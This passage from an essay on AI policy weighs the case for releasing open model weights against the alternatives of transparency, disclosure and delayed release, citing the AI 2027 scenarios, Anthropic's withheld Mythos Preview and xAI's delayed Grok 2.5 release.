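He cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by the AI Futures Project. Even in the happier scenario, the US government merges the AI laboratories under the president's control.

The case for open weights has some merit. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, for example, most people had to rely on reports of what it could do. A company can also cite safety as a respectable reason to keep a valuable product to itself. And if one government or company held the only powerful AI, no rival could check its power, which would be a serious danger even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

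But Petti treats open weights and transparency as the same thing. A company can keep its weights private and still publish test results, report accidents and let outsiders inspect its work. Safety campaigners have pushed to require such disclosure and inspection in California and New York, and AI companies have often resisted. Competition also explains much of the secrecy, since companies hide their training methods from rivals whether or not they fear superintelligence. *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast and not a recommendation, so it is also weak evidence of what its authors want.

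The third step is stronger for defensive tools, as the Hugging Face case showed. A company could partly answer that objection by releasing a model's weights after a delay. Elon Musk's xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, then about a year old. Researchers get a model to study and businesses get a free one, while defenders have had time to prepare. A delay is most useful against hacking, because software companies can fix flaws in the meantime. It helps much less against biological threats, because scientists won't have a vaccine ready for a virus that nobody has made yet.
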